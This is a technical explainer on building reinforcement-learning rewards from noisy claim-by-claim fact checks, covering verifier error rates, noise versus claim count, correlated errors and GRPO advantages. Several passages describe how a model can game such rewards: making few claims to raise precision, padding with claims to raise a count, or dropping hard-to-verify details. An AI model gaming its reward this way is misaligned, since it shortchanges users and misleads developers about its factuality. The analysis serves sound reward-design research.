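# Turning noisy claim-by-claim fact checks into a reward for a whole response

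## From claim verdicts to one reward

Language models write long, fluent answers that mix true statements with false ones. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to make fewer false statements. The model writes answers, an automatic procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an update makes high-reward answers more likely. In mathematics the reward is easy to compute because a program can compare the final answer with an answer key. A biography has no answer key and contains perhaps twenty or thirty separate statements, any of which may be wrong. The common approach is to check each statement separately and then combine the results into a single reward.

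A developer can turn claim verdicts into one reward in several ways, such as rewarding the share of claims that pass the check, the number that pass, or only answers in which every claim passes. Each rule favors a different kind of answer. The checker also makes mistakes, and a mistake that is harmless under one rule can be harmful under another.

### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Most of the experiments that follow use VeriScore, a checker from Song, Kim and Iyyer's *VERISCORE* (2024). It builds on the earlier checkers FActScore (2023), whose extraction method suits biographies, and SAFE (2024), which extended the approach to other subjects. All three break an answer into claims, look up evidence for each claim, and judge the claim against that evidence.

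During training, the model first answers each prompt several times. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) sampled four answers per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ran VeriScore on each.

VeriScore first uses a language model to extract claims from each sentence of the answer, with up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence as context. A claim is a single checkable statement about an event or a state, with whatever names, dates and places a reader would need to check it on its own. The extractor skips advice, opinions and fiction. In one example from its instructions, a sentence about the large, starchy, sweet-tasting tuberous roots of the sweet potato yields five claims.

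A score based on claim counts depends heavily on how finely the extractor splits the response. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. VeriScore is more careful, but when Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same responses with it twice in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the two runs returned identical claim lists for fewer than half of them.

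VeriScore then sends each claim to Google Search as a query and keeps up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short snippet. A language model, the verifier, compares the claim with those results. Its label for the claim, called the verdict, is "supported" only if the evidence backs every part of the claim and contradicts none.

Song and colleagues began with three labels: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. Human annotators marked 176 of 320 claims as supported, 9 as contradicted and 135 as inconclusive. Because contradiction was so rare, the researchers merged it with inconclusive into one label, unsupported. An unsupported verdict therefore usually means that ten search snippets did not show whether the claim was true, so a true but obscure claim gets the same verdict as an invented one.

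The original implementation of VeriScore took about two minutes per response, which is too slow for a training loop that has to score thousands of them. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the extraction, searches and labelling in parallel. *VeriFastScore* (2025) also builds a faster metric from VeriScore. VeriScore's error rates depend on the language model that runs it, and the choice of model varies between papers. Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct during training, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used GPT-5.

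### Counts and error rates

Suppose a response contains T claims, of which S are supported. Its precision is S divided by T, the share of claims supported. Because the verifier makes mistakes, true S, the number of claims that are actually true, can differ from observed S, the number that the verifier labels supported.

The verifier can go wrong in two directions. The false-support rate, a, is the chance that it accepts a false claim. The false-refute rate, b, is the chance that it rejects a true one. A true claim passes with probability 1 − b and a false claim with probability a, so on average

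expected observed S = (1 − b) × true S + a × (T − true S)

which rearranges to

expected observed S = a × T + J × true S, where J = 1 − a − b.

J measures how well the checker separates true claims from false ones. Replacing one false claim in a response with a true one raises true S by 1 and expected observed S by J. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses it for graders that pass or fail a whole computer program. A perfect grader has a J of 1, one that does no better than chance has a J of 0, and one that passes wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J. The same arithmetic holds for single claims, provided the chance of an error depends only on whether the claim is true. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, states this condition explicitly. The condition is strong, since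 a verifier may well do worse on long claims or claims about little-known people.

Few measured error rates exist for claim checkers. Song and colleagues compared several models' verdicts with human labels. GPT-4o agreed best overall, with an F1 score of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it scored only 0.73 on the unsupported claims.

The audit by Amatya and colleagues comes closer to measuring a and b. Two of the researchers independently judged 300 claims against the retrieved evidence. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected. These are percentages of accepted and rejected claims, whereas a and b are fractions of unsupported and supported claims, so the figures need converting. VeriScore matched the annotators on 84% of these claims overall, which implies that it had accepted about 60% of them. Out of every 100 claims,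 it accepted about 58 correctly and 2 wrongly, and rejected about 26 correctly and 14 wrongly. That makes a roughly 2 in 28, or 0.07, and b roughly 14 in 72, or 0.19.

Those figures probably overstate the verifier's accuracy. The annotators judged claims by the search results, not their own knowledge, so when the verifier rejects a true claim for which the search found nothing, the rejection counts as correct. b would be higher if measured against the truth. The calculation also leaves out the claims on which the annotators disagreed, about a fifth of those both labelled, and these are presumably the hard ones. The mix of claims also affects the figures, because the researchers balanced their sample across VeriScore's verdicts and real responses have no such balance.

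Other checkers have lower reported error rates. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared a different verifier with human labels on 1,000 claims and found error rates of 4.1% and 5.7% in the two directions. That gives a J of about 0.90, compared with the 0.74 or so implied by the audit of VeriScore.

### From a reward to an update

Once a rule has turned the verdicts into one reward per response, the training algorithm has to decide which responses to encourage. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for training on mathematics problems. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to estimate how well a response ought to score. GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt,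 collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and uses the group's own average as the standard:

advantage of response i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A response that scores above the average gets a positive advantage, and the update makes it more likely, while one that scores below the average gets a negative advantage and becomes less likely. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the model.

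GRPO gives the same advantage to every token (the word or word fragment that a model writes at each step) in a response. If an answer with sixteen true claims and four false ones scores above its group's average, the update reinforces all twenty claims. The verifier checks each claim separately, but the response-level reward combines the results into a single number that doesn't show which claims failed.

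GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length in tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this biases training. If two responses have the same negative advantage, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 800, each token of the longer response receives an eighth of the penalty that each token of the shorter one does. This favours longer responses among those that score badly. When the advantage is positive, each token of a shorter response receives more of the reward, which favours brevity.

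Liu and colleagues also objected to dividing by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to prompts on which all the responses score nearly alike. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), uses the reward minus the group mean as the advantage and divides by a constant instead of the response length. They tested it by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward began rising more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect responses on the test problems substantially shorter.

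Chen and colleagues use the Dr. GRPO form for factuality. With this form, the scale of the reward matters. Multiplying every reward by ten makes Dr. GRPO's advantages ten times larger, but it leaves GRPO's unchanged because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which also grows tenfold.

### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a model answers a request for a biography three times. Response A makes 5 claims, all true. Response B makes 20 claims, of which 16 are true. Response C makes 40, of which 26 are true. These sizes are realistic. Song and colleagues found median claim counts between 11 and 32 across six kinds of fact-seeking prompt, and the untrained Llama model in the study by Amatya and colleagues averaged about 28 claims per response.

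Suppose the verifier has a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, so J = 0.75. These illustrative rates are round numbers close to what the VeriScore audit implies, and they would differ for another checker or subject.

| Response | Claims (T) | True S | True precision | Expected observed S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| B | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 13.0 |
| C | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 21.5 |

The last column follows from the formula above. For C, the verifier accepts 80% of the 26 true claims (20.8) and 5% of the 14 false ones (0.7). A has no false claims, and the verifier rejects one in five of its true claims.

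Accuracy falls as the answers get longer, because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. Going from A to B adds 15 claims, 11 of them true, and going from B to C adds 20 more, only 10 of them true. Song and colleagues cite earlier work with FActScore that also found later facts in a long response to be less accurate than earlier ones.

Even if every verdict is correct, a reward equal to precision ranks A first and C last, while a reward equal to the number of supported claims ranks C first and A last. Either ranking can be reasonable, because C contains 21 more true claims than A, along with 14 false ones, and whether that makes it better depends on who is reading and why. But a model can exploit precision by making fewer claims. As Chen and colleagues point out, one correct fact is far easier to produce than fifty without a mistake, and both earn a perfect score. A model can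 exploit a plain count by adding claims, since false ones aren't penalized and any further claim might be true.

If A, B and C make up a GRPO group, precision gives them advantages of about +1.28, −0.12 and −1.16, while the count gives them −1.24, +0.04 and +1.20. Precision therefore trains the model towards answers of 5 claims and the count trains it towards answers of 40, even though both use the same verdicts and all the verdicts are correct.

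## How verdict errors grow or shrink with the number of claims

The effect of a verifier's mistake on the reward depends on how many claims the response makes. If the verifier wrongly rejects one true claim, precision falls by 0.20 for response A, 0.05 for B and 0.025 for C, which make 5, 20 and 40 claims. The count of supported claims falls by one in each case. A longer response also gives the verifier more chances to err. As responses get longer, precision therefore becomes steadier and the count less steady, at least when the errors are unrelated to one another.

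### The mean and the noise

Each verdict is scored 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is the usual measure of noise. On a true claim the verdict is 1 with probability 1 − b, so it averages 1 − b and has variance b(1 − b). On a false claim it averages a and has variance a(1 − a). With the example's rates of a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, the variance is 0.16 for a true claim and 0.0475 for a false one. Most of the noise therefore comes from true claims, which this verifier misjudges more often.

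The expected count, as before, is a × T + J × true S. Dividing it by T gives

expected observed precision = a + J × true precision

Two responses with the same true precision have the same expected score, whether they make five claims or fifty. But adding claims does not bring the score closer to the true precision. If a response made a thousand claims and 80% of them were true, its score would still be very near 0.65.

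In this example, the verifier understates precision for any response in which more than a fifth of the claims are true. At that fraction, a/(a + b), wrongly accepted claims balance wrongly rejected ones. The average undercount does grow with length, from 1.0 claim for A to 3.0 for B and 4.5 for C.

To find the noise, suppose that errors are independent, so that a mistake on one claim does not change the chance of a mistake on another. Variances of independent quantities add, which gives

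variance of observed S = true S × b(1 − b) + (T − true S) × a(1 − a)

For A the variance is 5 × 0.16 = 0.80, and the standard deviation is 0.89. If a response doubles in length at the same precision, the variance doubles and the standard deviation rises by a factor of √2, so noise in the count grows as √T. Precision is the count divided by T, so its noise is proportional to √T/T, or 1/√T, and halving that noise takes four times as many claims.

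| Response | Mean observed precision | Noise in precision | Mean observed S | Noise in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 claims, 5 true) | 0.80 | 0.18 | 4.0 | 0.89 |
| B (20 claims, 16 true) | 0.65 | 0.08 | 13.0 | 1.66 |
| C (40 claims, 26 true) | 0.54 | 0.05 | 21.5 | 2.20 |

Rad and colleagues use a larger variance, q(1 − q), for graders that pass or fail whole programs, where q is the probability of a pass. This variance reflects both whether the program is good and whether the grader judges it correctly. For the claims in B, q is 0.65, so the variance is about 0.23 per claim. Verdict errors account for 0.14 of that. The other 0.09 comes from some claims being true and others false, a difference that a factuality reward should detect.

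### How often luck reverses a ranking

Suppose the reward is precision and the model produces both A and B for the same prompt. On average, A scores 0.15 higher. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is the square root of their summed variances, about 0.20, so the average gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation. Under a normal approximation, B outscores A 22% of the time. An exact count of the possible outcomes gives 19%, with ties in a further 6% of cases.

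Most of this noise comes from A. About a quarter of the time, the verifier rejects at least two of A's five true claims, which lowers A's precision to 0.60 or less. Precision varies less for the longer responses, so C outscores B on it only about 13% of the time, even though the average gap between them is smaller.

The count produces far fewer reversals between these responses. C's expected count is 8.5 claims above B's, and the noise in the difference is about 2.8, so B comes out ahead roughly once in a thousand comparisons. The count is noisier in absolute terms, but the gap between short and long responses grows faster than the noise. Verdict errors will therefore rarely stop a count reward from favouring the longer answer, even when that answer is worse for the reader.

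The two rewards always rank responses of equal length the same way, because both scores have the same denominator. Suppose two responses each make 20 claims, one with 16 true and the other with 15. The expected difference in their counts is J, or 0.75, and the noise in that difference is about 2.3. By the normal approximation, the less accurate response scores higher about 37% of the time. If that response has 12 true claims instead of 15, the figure falls to about 9%. A single comparison can therefore detect a large difference in accuracy but is unreliable for a difference of one claim.

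### Errors with a common cause

The assumption that verdict errors are independent is hard to defend for claims in the same response. The claims in a biography are mostly about one person, so if the search returns pages about someone else with the same name, the verifier may reject all the true ones. *Modular Fact-Checking with Retrieval, Verification, and Confidence Calibration*, known as *R2VC* (2026), lists retrieving pages about the wrong person as the most common retrieval failure among its hand-labelled errors. The wrong page can also support a claim by accident. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, imagine an extractor that turns a sentence about Stephen Miller, "the architect" of Donald Trump's immigration policies, into the claim that Miller has been described as an architect. A page about a building architect named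 John Miller would then support that claim.

Incomplete evidence also affects many claims at once. Amatya and colleagues used the same verifier to recheck biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. For the untrained model, the number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 5.5. Across models, Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The verifier rejects true claims that are missing from the article, and an article that omits one detail of a career probably omits others.

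The checker's design can add to the problem. VeriScore searches for each claim separately, though searches about the same person may well return overlapping pages. The faster metric in *VeriFastScore* searches for each sentence, pools the results (about 186 snippets per response) and judges all the claims in one pass, so one misleading snippet could affect several verdicts. Near-duplicate claims are an extreme case. In one biography that Amatya and colleagues found, VeriScore twice extracted the claim that the subject was a community leader and counted both as supported, although the second verdict adds almost no information.

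Let ρ be the correlation between any two verdicts in a response once the truth of the claims is fixed. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always move together. Suppose for simplicity that every verdict has the same variance σ². The T verdicts contribute Tσ² to the variance of the count, as before, and each of the T(T − 1) ordered pairs now adds ρσ². Dividing the total by T² gives the variance of precision:

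variance of observed precision = σ²(1 + (T − 1)ρ)/T = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/T

As claims are added, the term with T in the denominator shrinks but the other term, ρσ², stays the same. Noise in precision therefore never falls below √ρ × σ, and noise in the count eventually grows in proportion to T instead of √T.

Survey statisticians met the same problem when they interviewed several people from one household, and they express the loss as an effective sample size:

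effective number of claims = T/(1 + (T − 1)ρ)

With 30 claims and ρ = 0.1, this is 30/3.9, or about 7.7. Another 30 claims raise it only to 8.7, and it stays below 1/ρ = 10 however many claims are added.

If every pair of verdicts in the example has a correlation of 0.1, the noise in precision rises from 0.18 to 0.21 for A, from 0.08 to 0.14 for B and from 0.05 to 0.12 for C. A's noise is then less than twice C's, down from more than three times when the errors were independent. The noise in the count rises only slightly for A, from 0.89 to 1.06, but more than doubles for C, from 2.20 to 4.74. If the errors in A are unrelated to those in B, the chance that B beats A on precision rises from 22% to about 28%.

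Modest variation in error rates is enough to produce a correlation of 0.1. Suppose the false-refute rate averages 0.20 but is 0.05 for famous people and 0.35 for obscure ones, in equal numbers. Across all the biographies, verdicts on two true claims about the same person then have a correlation of about 0.14, even if the errors are independent for any one person. All answers about that person share this shift in the error rate, which matters when they are compared with one another. Error rates can vary much more than this. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

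### Measured correlations

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured correlated verifier errors in a related setting, mathematics problems. Xin used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate eight answers to each of 24,998 problems, then checked them with automatic rules. The correlation between errors on answers to the same problem was 0.53, which makes eight answers worth about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was almost zero for answers with a unit written in words and 0.69 for answers containing square roots. Xin points out that shared difficulty may explain part of the overall figure, since pooling easy and hard problems creates a correlation, just as pooling famous and obscure people does.

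Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had each of seven language models judge ten times whether the same response agreed with a reference answer. On 150 items from a set with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, correlations between a model's repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. If claim checking behaves similarly, asking a verifier about each claim ten times and averaging the verdicts would remove little of the error. Using several different verifiers may not help much either, since Gupta and Joshi report that a panel of nine leading models was equivalent to about two independent votes.

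The correlation of 0.1 between different claims in one response is an assumption. Neither experiment measured it, and the audit by Amatya and colleagues can't be used to estimate it because they drew at most one claim from each response. The overall correlations in both experiments are larger, but several answers to one problem, or several judgments of one answer, have more in common than two claims about different parts of someone's life.

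### The averaging theorem

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, prove the same pattern for another kind of averaged reward. They put N mathematics problems into one prompt. The model solves them in order within a shared limit on length, and the accuracy reward is the share of the N problems it gets right. If p₁ to p_N are the model's chances of solving each problem, the reward fluctuates around their average. Yang and colleagues show that when the outcomes are independent given those chances,

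variance of the reward = (1/N²) × the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ 1/(4N)

The bound holds because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. The same reasoning applies to independent verdicts, with N replaced by T, so the standard deviation in precision due to verdict errors is at most 1/(2√T) for any a and b. For 20 claims that limit is 0.11, compared with 0.08 in the example.

Yang and colleagues also derive the variance when the problems are not independent. It then includes a covariance term for each pair of problems, which can prevent it from falling as 1/N. One source of dependence is the shared limit, because a long solution to the first problem leaves less room for the others. For an average of N equally correlated training updates, they derive a variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N), which cannot fall below ρσ², the same lower bound as in the formula for claims.

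The theorem is about batched problems, not claims. Its noise comes from the model sometimes solving a problem and sometimes failing, while the noise in a factuality reward comes from the verifier. The trainer also chooses N, the number of problems per prompt, and unfinished problems count as wrong. Yang and colleagues keep this denominator fixed because a model could otherwise raise its score by skipping hard problems. Precision lacks this protection because it divides by the number of claims the model chose to make. The experiments all use three problems per prompt, so they don't show how the noise changes with N and support the theorem only indirectly.

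### Error rates from the human audit

The example's rates of 0.05 and 0.20 are rounded from the audit by Amatya and colleagues, but the audit is also consistent with quite different rates. They drew 50 claims from each of six models, and annotators labelled the claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. The annotators could answer that the evidence was inconclusive, which counted as unsupported, as it does for VeriScore.

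The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims that both had labelled, leaving 203 claims with a consensus label. VeriScore matched the consensus on 84% of these. It agreed with one annotator 80% of the time and with the other 75%, so it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other.

In the audit, the verifier was right on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of the claims it rejected. To convert these figures into a and b, we also need the share of claims that the verifier accepts.

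If VeriScore accepts 50 of 100 claims, the same proportion as in the sample that Amatya and colleagues drew, then 48.5 of the accepted claims are true and 1.5 are false. Of the 50 rejected claims, 17.5 are true and 32.5 are false. VeriScore therefore accepts 1.5 of the 34 false claims, so a is about 0.04, and rejects 17.5 of the 66 true claims, so b is about 0.27. Among the consensus claims alone, VeriScore accepted about 60%, and the same calculation gives the earlier estimates of roughly 0.07 and 0.19.

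The researchers balanced their sample by verdict, so neither of those shares describes ordinary responses. The better choice is the share of claims that VeriScore accepts in the responses a developer wants to score. For the untrained model, VeriScore accepted on average 12.0 of 27.6 claims per biography, and 19.9 of 29.4 per response on Alpaca-Fact, a set of more general fact-seeking instructions.

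| Share of claims accepted | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% (biographies) | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 50% (balanced sample) | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 68% (Alpaca-Fact) | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

These estimates assume that the 97% and 65% apply equally to both kinds of prompt, which the audit is too small to check. The estimate of a is based on about four wrongly accepted claims. The 65% comes from about 80 rejected claims, so sampling error alone could move it by ten points either way. That would put b anywhere from 0.20 to 0.32 on the balanced sample. VeriScore had rejected most of the claims without a consensus label, and its accuracy on those is unknown. Using the balanced-sample rates rather than the rounded ones raises the chance that B beats A on precision from 22% to about 26%, even with independent errors.

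The direction of the errors is also uncertain. *VeriFastScore* reports a human check of 401 claims from 21 responses, in which 8.5% of the verdicts were wrong. About three quarters of these errors were false claims marked as supported. If the checker accepted 59% of the claims, the share in the metric's main test data, then a is about 0.14 and b about 0.04. J would be 0.82, better than any row of the table, but the verifier would overstate the precision of every response in which fewer than about 79% of the claims are true. VeriScore's error rates from the audit imply understatement over most of that range. A developer who borrows error rates from another checker can therefore get the sign of the bias wrong.

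### The number of claims is noisy too

The calculations so far treat T as known, but two runs of VeriScore often extract different claims from the same response. VeriScore also extracts text that nobody could check. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims. The researchers also found that VeriScore had extracted bare song titles from one biography and labelled them supported.

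Switching extraction methods can change T severalfold. Metropolitansky and Larson ran their own method, Claimify, and three others on the same 396 answers, all with the same GPT-4o model. VeriScore's method produced 7,475 claims (about 19 per answer), Claimify produced 12,533, SAFE produced 24,185, and DnD produced 29,036 (about 73 per answer). Metropolitansky and Larson argue that splitting text into claims has no natural end point. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but one could also extract the claim that California exists.

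Two checkers can disagree about a response because they extract different claims or because they give the same claim different verdicts. When the faster metric in *VeriFastScore* used its own sentence-level searches, it reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label, gave 17.6% a different label, and left out 15%.

The effect on the reward depends on how the extractor's output varies. If the extractor misses each claim in B independently with a probability of 10%, the noise in the count rises from 1.66 to 1.84 and the noise in precision rises by a similar proportion, from 0.083 to about 0.09. If the extractor instead splits sentences more finely on one run and finds 22 claims rather than 20, with the same mix of true and false, the expected precision stays at 0.65 but the expected count rises from 13.0 to 14.3. That shift is almost as large as the noise from all the verdict errors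 together.

Finer splitting doesn't make precision more reliable either if the new claims overlap. Suppose an extractor turns each of B's 20 claims into four versions of the same statement, and the verifier gives all four the same verdict. The independence formula gives a noise in precision of 0.04 for 80 claims, but the true figure is still 0.08 because the verifier has made only 20 separate judgments. The expected count still rises from 13 to 52.

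## When errors cancel in the advantage and when they bias it

Training compares each response with others to the same prompt, so a verifier error that changes all their scores by the same amount has no effect. Errors that differ between responses do affect training. Some average out over many updates, but others consistently favour the same kind of response.

### What subtracting the group mean removes

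Expected observed precision is a + J × true precision, so the constant a appears in every response's score and also in the group mean. When Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score, this leaves

expected advantage = J × (true precision − mean true precision of the group)

For responses A, B and C, a perfect verifier would give advantages of +0.183, −0.017 and −0.167. The example verifier, with J = 0.75, gives +0.138, −0.013 and −0.125, each exactly three quarters as large before rounding. Gupta and Joshi state the same result for graders that pass or fail a whole response.

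Missing evidence has a similar effect. Suppose the search finds little about an obscure subject, so the verifier rejects half of the true claims instead of a fifth. The average observed precision of the three responses falls from 0.66 to 0.42, but this shared fall cancels in the advantages. J drops to 0.45, which shrinks the advantages by 40% but keeps their order. If the search finds nothing and the verifier rejects every claim, all three responses score zero and the prompt has no effect on the model.

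Subtracting a baseline does not introduce bias. Liu and colleagues include the standard proof, which relies on a model's next-token probabilities summing to 1. Adding a constant to every reward pushes all the probabilities up, but they can't all rise, so the pushes cancel on average. The group mean includes the response's own reward, but in a group of G responses this only multiplies the advantage by (G − 1)/G.

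Whether a shared mistake cancels can also depend on the reward. Suppose A, B and C all give the subject's correct birth date and the verifier rejects it each time. Under a count reward, the advantages don't change because every response loses one supported claim. Under precision, the same mistake counts against A, because A is the shortest response and its score falls the most.

### Errors that survive the subtraction

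With a count reward, the a × T term cancels only if the responses make equal numbers of claims. Otherwise,

expected advantage = a × (T − mean T) + J × (true S − mean true S)

For C, the first term is +0.9 and the second is +7.75. The first term is small because the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, but it grows with the number of claims, even if they are all false. Twenty invented claims raise the expected count by 1.0 when a is 0.05, and by 2.8 when a is 0.14, the rate implied by the human check in *VeriFastScore*. A developer who knew the value of a could subtract it for each claim in the response, leaving J × true S.

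Error rates that depend on the kind of claim are harder to remove, because the model can choose which kind to make. Suppose the verifier rejects 5% of true general statements, such as that someone was a politician, and 35% of true but obscure details, such as which committee she joined in 1974. The previous section used the same two rates for famous and obscure people, but that difference does little harm because all the responses in a group are about the same person.

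A response with 20 true general statements would have an expected precision of 0.95, and one with 20 true obscure details would have 0.65. Even if six of the general statements were false, the general response would still score higher, at 0.68. Over many updates, the model would learn to leave out details that the search is unlikely to confirm.

This example assumes the two rates, since the audits of VeriScore did not report error rates by how specific a claim was. The direction of the difference between them is plausible, because fewer pages are likely to confirm an obscure detail. In the closest measurement, cited by Gupta and Joshi, a verifier rejected correct answers far more often on hard problems than on easy ones.

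### Picking the best of ten

Random verdict errors do not bias Dr. GRPO's average update. A short response that scores too high by chance is reinforced too much, and one that scores too low is reinforced too little, but these errors cancel over many samples. Selecting responses by score prevents this cancellation because it keeps the responses that scored too high and discards those that scored too low.

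Suppose a developer samples ten responses, five with 5 claims and five with 40, and trains the model on the one with the highest observed precision. All ten are exactly 80% true, so their expected score is 0.65 regardless of length. The noise in the score is about 0.17 for the short responses and 0.06 for the long ones. If verdict errors are independent, a short response scores highest about 92% of the time, because it needs four supported verdicts out of five to score 0.80, while a long one needs 32 out of 40.

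The developer would therefore be training the model to write short answers, although short answers don't earn a higher reward on average. The lowest-scoring response is usually short too, so a method that trains on pairs of the best and worst responses would mostly use short ones. Chen and colleagues match the responses in their preference pairs for length.

### Dividing by length and by spread

GRPO uses every response, but because it divides by length, it gives each token of A more weight than each token of C. Suppose each claim takes 20 tokens, so that A has 100 tokens and C has 800. With precision as the reward, their GRPO advantages are +1.28 and −1.16, nearly equal in size. After the division, each token of A gets a push of +0.0128 and each token of C a push of −0.0015, so training encourages A's wording much more strongly than it discourages C's. With a count reward the signs reverse,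 and the stronger push is against A.

Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of by response length, which keeps each token's weight in the update proportional to its response's advantage. The problem with dividing by length isn't confined to GRPO. All five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization that Liu and colleagues examined did so too, even though the method's published objective does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

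Removing the length division doesn't change what the reward itself favours. With a count reward, Dr. GRPO still trains the model towards C.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can magnify verdict noise. Suppose eight responses to a prompt each make 20 claims, 16 of them true. Their scores differ only because of verifier errors, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Dividing by 0.08 produces advantages with a typical size of 1, the same as in a group with large real differences. Dr. GRPO skips this division, so the advantages stay at about 0.08 and a group that differs only through verifier errors has less influence.

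*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) derives how random errors in pass/fail grading change the average update. Under Dr. GRPO, the average update is exactly J times the update from a perfect grader, where J is one minus the sum of the grader's two error rates. Under GRPO, it is also multiplied by the ratio of the clean rewards' standard deviation to the noisy rewards'. For a grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, J is 0.70. GRPO's overall factor is also about 0.70 when the model answers half the questions correctly, but it falls to 0.47 when the model answers 90% correctly. Under GRPO, errors therefore weaken the signal most on prompts where the responses would have scored nearly alike without them.

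### Experiments with injected errors

Several groups have tested how much error they can add to a correct reward before training suffers. They mostly used mathematics and code, and nearly all gave a single verdict for each response. Their results may not carry over to a reward that averages twenty or thirty claim verdicts, because averaging removes part of the noise before the reward reaches the model, and none of these experiments tested claim verdicts.

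Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems, sampling eight programs for each. They ran the programs against unit tests and then flipped the verdicts at random. They trained the model five times in each setting, for 1,410 steps per run. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
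|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy improved when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was slightly negative. This fits the paper's theory, in which the share of wrong answers falls at a rate proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the observed rewards. The theory also predicts that any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy. The experiment does not test that prediction, because every noisy run was still less accurate than the clean run when training stopped.

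At a J of 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more damage than rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues relate this to how quickly errors disappear late in training. But their formula for that stage predicts better results from the grader that never rejects a correct program, and that grader did worse.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a better explanation. At the start, the grader that only makes false rejections passes about 4% of programs, so the standard deviation is 0.19. The grader that only makes false acceptances passes about 74%, so the standard deviation is 0.44. The same J therefore gives more than twice the learning signal with the first grader. If the model already solved 90% of the problems, the standard deviations would be 0.44 for the first grader and 0.17 for the second, and the comparison would reverse. False acceptances may therefore do more harm only on hard problems,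 and only in methods that divide by the standard deviation.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used a setup closer to claim checking. Their reward for a Python program was the share of three unit tests it passed, so each response received three verdicts. They trained models on 374 problems, flipping 10% of the verdicts in four patterns, and then used correct verdicts to score the models on 90 other problems.

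| Verdicts that flip together | Best score, Qwen3 8B | Best score, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All verdicts on all responses to a prompt | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's verdicts on all responses | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All verdicts on one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| None; each verdict flips separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips shared by the whole group lowered the score by at most 1.4 points, while flips applied separately to each response lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

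Flipping every verdict in a group reverses all its advantages. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, or 0.8 times when p is 10%. Most groups still give a correct ranking, and a few give a reversed one. Flipping verdicts individually instead scrambles the ranking within many groups. Qwen3 8B lost only about 2 points when 30% of groups were reversed, but did substantially worse at 40%.

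Verdict errors on individual claims most resemble the separate flips, but with twenty claims instead of three tests, each error moves the average much less. An error that affects all of one response's verdicts is closer to a search that returns pages about the wrong person for that response alone. The correlated errors that Xin measured on mathematics answers fall between the shared and separate patterns. Plesner and colleagues also drew new flips each time a problem came up, whereas a fact missing from the search results is likely to be missing every time.

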